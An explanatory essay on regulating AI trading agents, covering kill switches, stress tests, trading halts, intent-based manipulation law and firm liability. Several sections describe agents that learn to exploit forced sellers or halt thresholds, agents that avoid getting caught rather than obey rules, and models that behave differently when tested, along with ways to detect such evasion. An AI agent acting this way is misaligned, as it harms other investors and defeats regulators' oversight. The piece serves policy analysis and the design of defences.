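The FSB published the final version of its guidance on 15 October 2026. It contains 12 practices, four on how an organisation governs AI and eight on managing each use of it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them and describes them as voluntary. The most relevant change from the June draft is that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB also dropped a suggestion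 that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now reminds firms that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

Any plan to sell a share heavily while holding put options on it might be a useful trigger for human review of a trading agent. Building such a position can take hours, which gives a person time to object, but they may have only seconds once a crash like that of 2010 has begun. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does, and the FSB said the same about watching agents in real time.

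People can still switch an agent off. Hall wants a kill switch on every trading algorithm, and the FSB describes versions ranging from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover to human traders. A sudden shutdown can be risky. If an arbitrage agent has bought $100 million of shares and is switched off before it sells the matching futures, its owner is left with a $100 million bet on the market, perhaps in the middle of a crash. Whoever presses the switch needs to know what the agent holds and what it was about to do.

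### Training an agent on the rulebook

Hall proposed that developers train agents like Flo on the regulators' own rules. He took the idea from a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, in which a language model criticises its own answers against a written "constitution" and then learns from the corrections. Regulators or exchanges could require the constitution to include their rulebook, though Hall wasn't sure this was necessary, because managers already have to make their algorithms comply. He expected each firm to adapt the rules to its own models, update the training whenever an agent's behaviour departed from what the regulator intended, and repeat the training so the agent didn't forget the rules.

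This seems practical for a language model, which can read a rule and apply it to a trade before making it. A Q-learning agent can't read rules, so its developers would need a second program to score each order against them, and the agent would then learn to place orders that score well. Byrd trained the guided agents this way.

The rules may also be too narrow. They prohibit manipulation, but a trader may usually sell a falling share, even while holding put options. An agent that obeyed every rule could still deepen a crash. A new rule would have to distinguish Flo's sale from an honest investor's, and the two orders might be identical.

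### Testing an agent under stress

European firms already have to stress-test their trading algorithms, but part of the test only checks capacity. A firm's systems must be able to handle twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, according to a February briefing from ESMA (2026), the European Union's markets regulator. Flo could easily pass this part. Firms must also test that their algorithms don't contribute to disorderly markets, which is much closer to what Hall wanted, but ESMA recognises that the extent of this testing varies widely between firms.

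Firms do test agents thoroughly when their own money is at risk. The FSB describes a large bank that postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business after finding that the model didn't consistently beat the existing one and that its training data weren't representative. An agent that reliably made money in crashes would have done much better on a test like that.

Hall proposed tests with a different aim, which would place agents in simulated markets with other agents and search for hidden habits that amplify shocks. Random testing can easily miss such habits. If an agent misbehaves in one scenario out of 1,000, a tester who runs 1,000 random scenarios still has a 37% chance of missing it. A tester who suspects that the agent exploits forced sellers can do better by varying the size of the shock and the price at which a fund must sell, then checking whether the agent's selling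 jumps when the shock brings the market price close to that level. But the tester has to think of including a forced seller, because the simulation would never reveal the habit without one.

Test results also go out of date. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. An agent that learns from every trade changes constantly, so its owner would have to decide how much it may change before it needs retesting. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026) reports that the regulator has told firms to pay particular attention to machine learning in this year's self-assessments.

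### Obeying a rule or avoiding detection

Hall wanted tests to determine whether an agent had learned only to avoid getting caught. This is difficult because such an agent can behave just like one that respects the rules. Suppose a manipulative trade earns $100,000 and the fine for it is $1 million. If the chance of a fine is 20%, the trade loses $100,000 on average, and an agent that cares only about profit will avoid it. If the chance falls to 5%, the trade gains $50,000 on average. An agent that respects the rules would refuse the trade in both cases, so a tester can reduce the simulated surveillance and check whether the agent starts making the trade.

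This works only if the agent is still learning or can tell that the surveillance has changed. A fixed policy with no information about surveillance will behave the same way in both markets, whatever its reasons. Language models are the easiest agents to train on a rulebook, but they are probably the hardest to test for obedience to it, because they may be able to work out that they are in a test. Breeden points to evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use.

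Developers can at least avoid training an agent against their only detector. They can use one detector in training and hold back another measure, such as other traders' losses. If the agent improves a lot on the first but little on the second, that suggests it has learned to evade the detector. Better surveillance would make evasion harder. Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, said that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which he runs, was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets, where it has large data sets to search. Such monitoring raises the chance of catching known kinds of abuse, but it doesn't show that a trading agent would behave well if nobody were watching.

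### Trading halts

Exchanges can halt trading without knowing why prices are falling or which agent is selling. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the 1987 crash to give buyers time to arrive. Trading in shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

The five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010 is good evidence for halts, because prices steadied as soon as trading resumed. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that these halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But the exchanges were reviewing their own rule, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it.

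Critics argue that halts can draw prices towards the level that triggers them. A trader who expects a halt after a 7% fall may sell at 6% for fear of being unable to sell later. If many traders do this, the market falls 7% when it otherwise might not have. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that this could happen, and Hui Chen and three colleagues reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*.

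This seems to have happened in China. On 4 January 2016, the first day of a new circuit-breaker rule, share prices fell 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within minutes of trading resuming, prices were down 7% for the day, which closed the market. The same thing happened on 7 January, after less than 15 minutes of trading in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including weak economic news, so the rule may not have caused the whole fall. The two thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six under the American rule, which left little room to sell after the first halt. The experience is strong evidence against that design and weaker evidence against halts in general.

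The critics' argument is stronger when trading agents can learn. If traders rush to sell as a halt approaches, the threshold works like the leveraged fund's limit in the earlier Flo example, except that the exchange publishes it. An agent could learn to sell short after a 5.5% fall, push the price down to where the rush begins, and buy back before trading stops.

Halts in one market can also disrupt others. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Arbitrageurs could not easily tell what a fund was worth when some of the shares it held weren't trading, and the prices of several funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

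### Stopping AI trading across a whole market

In a June 2026 speech, Breeden went further and asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to halts or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a design. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough.

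A guardrail that stopped everyone would be an ordinary halt, and to stop only AI, exchanges would have to know which orders came from AI. European firms already label orders that an algorithm generates, but the label is far too broad for this purpose. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer decides even the timing or size of an order, and it notes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. Stopping all algorithmic trading would stop most buyers as well as sellers, and the shutdown of many dealers' systems in May 2010 showed how much damage that can do.

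A narrower label, covering only agents that learn or choose their own strategies, would avoid some of this. But firms would have to report honestly which agents it covered, and some of those agents might be buying. An authority could allow AI agents to buy but not to sell, though a short seller closing a position also buys, and an arbitrageur usually has to buy and sell.

The word "faulty" is also a problem. In a crash, Val might be faulty, but Flo would be working as its developers trained it to. An official with a few minutes to decide would see one agent losing money and another making it, and could easily switch off the wrong one.

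### Laws that depend on intent

In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing with trading programs, the first criminal conviction under the American ban. The programmer who wrote them testified that they were designed to move the market with large orders and to avoid having those orders filled. Coscia's instructions were good evidence of what he intended. If he had only told a Q-learning agent to maximise profit and it had learned to make the same trades, prosecutors would not have had such instructions to use as evidence, and he might not have intended to spoof.

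The law treats this case differently in different places. In outline:

| Place | Civil rules on manipulation | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Spoofing requires intent to cancel, and creating an artificial price generally requires intent to create it. For deceptive schemes, recklessness can be enough. | Prosecutors must prove a knowing or wilful violation. |
| European Union | Misleading signals or an artificial price can break the rules whatever anyone intended. | Most member states must punish serious manipulation if it is intentional. |
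| United Kingdom | The same test, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. | Somebody must have intended to create the misleading impression. |

An American firm therefore has some reason not to examine its agent closely. If it discovers the agent spoofing and leaves it running, it gives prosecutors the evidence of intent they lacked. A firm that never checks can say it didn't know, although extreme carelessness may count as recklessness.

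The European test avoids this problem but still requires a judgement about which signals are misleading. Frequent cancellations alone don't prove that they were, so a regulator that can't show intent has to show that the orders gave a false picture of supply or demand. The rules also allow a defence for trades that have legitimate reasons and follow accepted market practice, so the firm may still have to explain what its agent was doing.

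American regulators can sometimes punish a firm for poor controls without having to show that anyone meant to disrupt the market. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $12 million for inadequate safeguards. Knight's losses made the fault obvious, but an agent that disrupts a market and makes money may never prompt an investigation.

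### Holding the firm responsible

Regulators increasingly say that the firm using an agent must answer for it, whoever built it. ESMA states that a firm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules even if it bought the algorithm. Hall applies the same reasoning to managers, arguing that one who chooses a complicated network over a simpler model accepts the consequences of that choice and can't use the network's unexpected behavior as an excuse. British authorities can pursue a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, even if the manager didn't intend it.

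There is a good case for making the firm pay for the damage its agent causes, whatever the firm intended. The firm chooses the reward, keeps the profit and can test the agent before using it, while the people who lose money in a crash can do none of these things. Liability would also give the firm a reason to add a penalty for harm to the agent's reward, which it would not have done voluntarily.

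Holding firms responsible for the damage they cause works much less well if authorities rarely discover it. In the worked example, a firm that always paid for others' losses would sell 2.5 units. If it paid only one time in ten, it would sell about 7.7, and other people would lose about $178 instead of $19. Making it pay ten times the damage whenever it was caught would restore the right incentive on average. Taking back only the profit would not restore it, because the firm would keep its gains the other nine times.

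A firm also cannot pay more than it has. A trading firm with $100 million of its own money has no more to lose from causing $10 billion of damage than from causing $100 million, so liability works best together with limits on size. Responsibility is also hard to divide when no single agent would have caused the harm alone. In Dou and colleagues' study, each colluding speculator traded cautiously only because the other did, and a court would have to decide how much of the loss each owner was responsible for.

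Making the firm solely responsible to the regulator may also seem unfair when a supplier designed the agent and knows more about it. ESMA's answer is that the firm should buy an algorithm only on terms that let it examine the test records and switch the algorithm off without the supplier's consent. That would be a considerable change for many firms, since most in the Bank of England's survey didn't claim to understand their suppliers' AI systems in depth.
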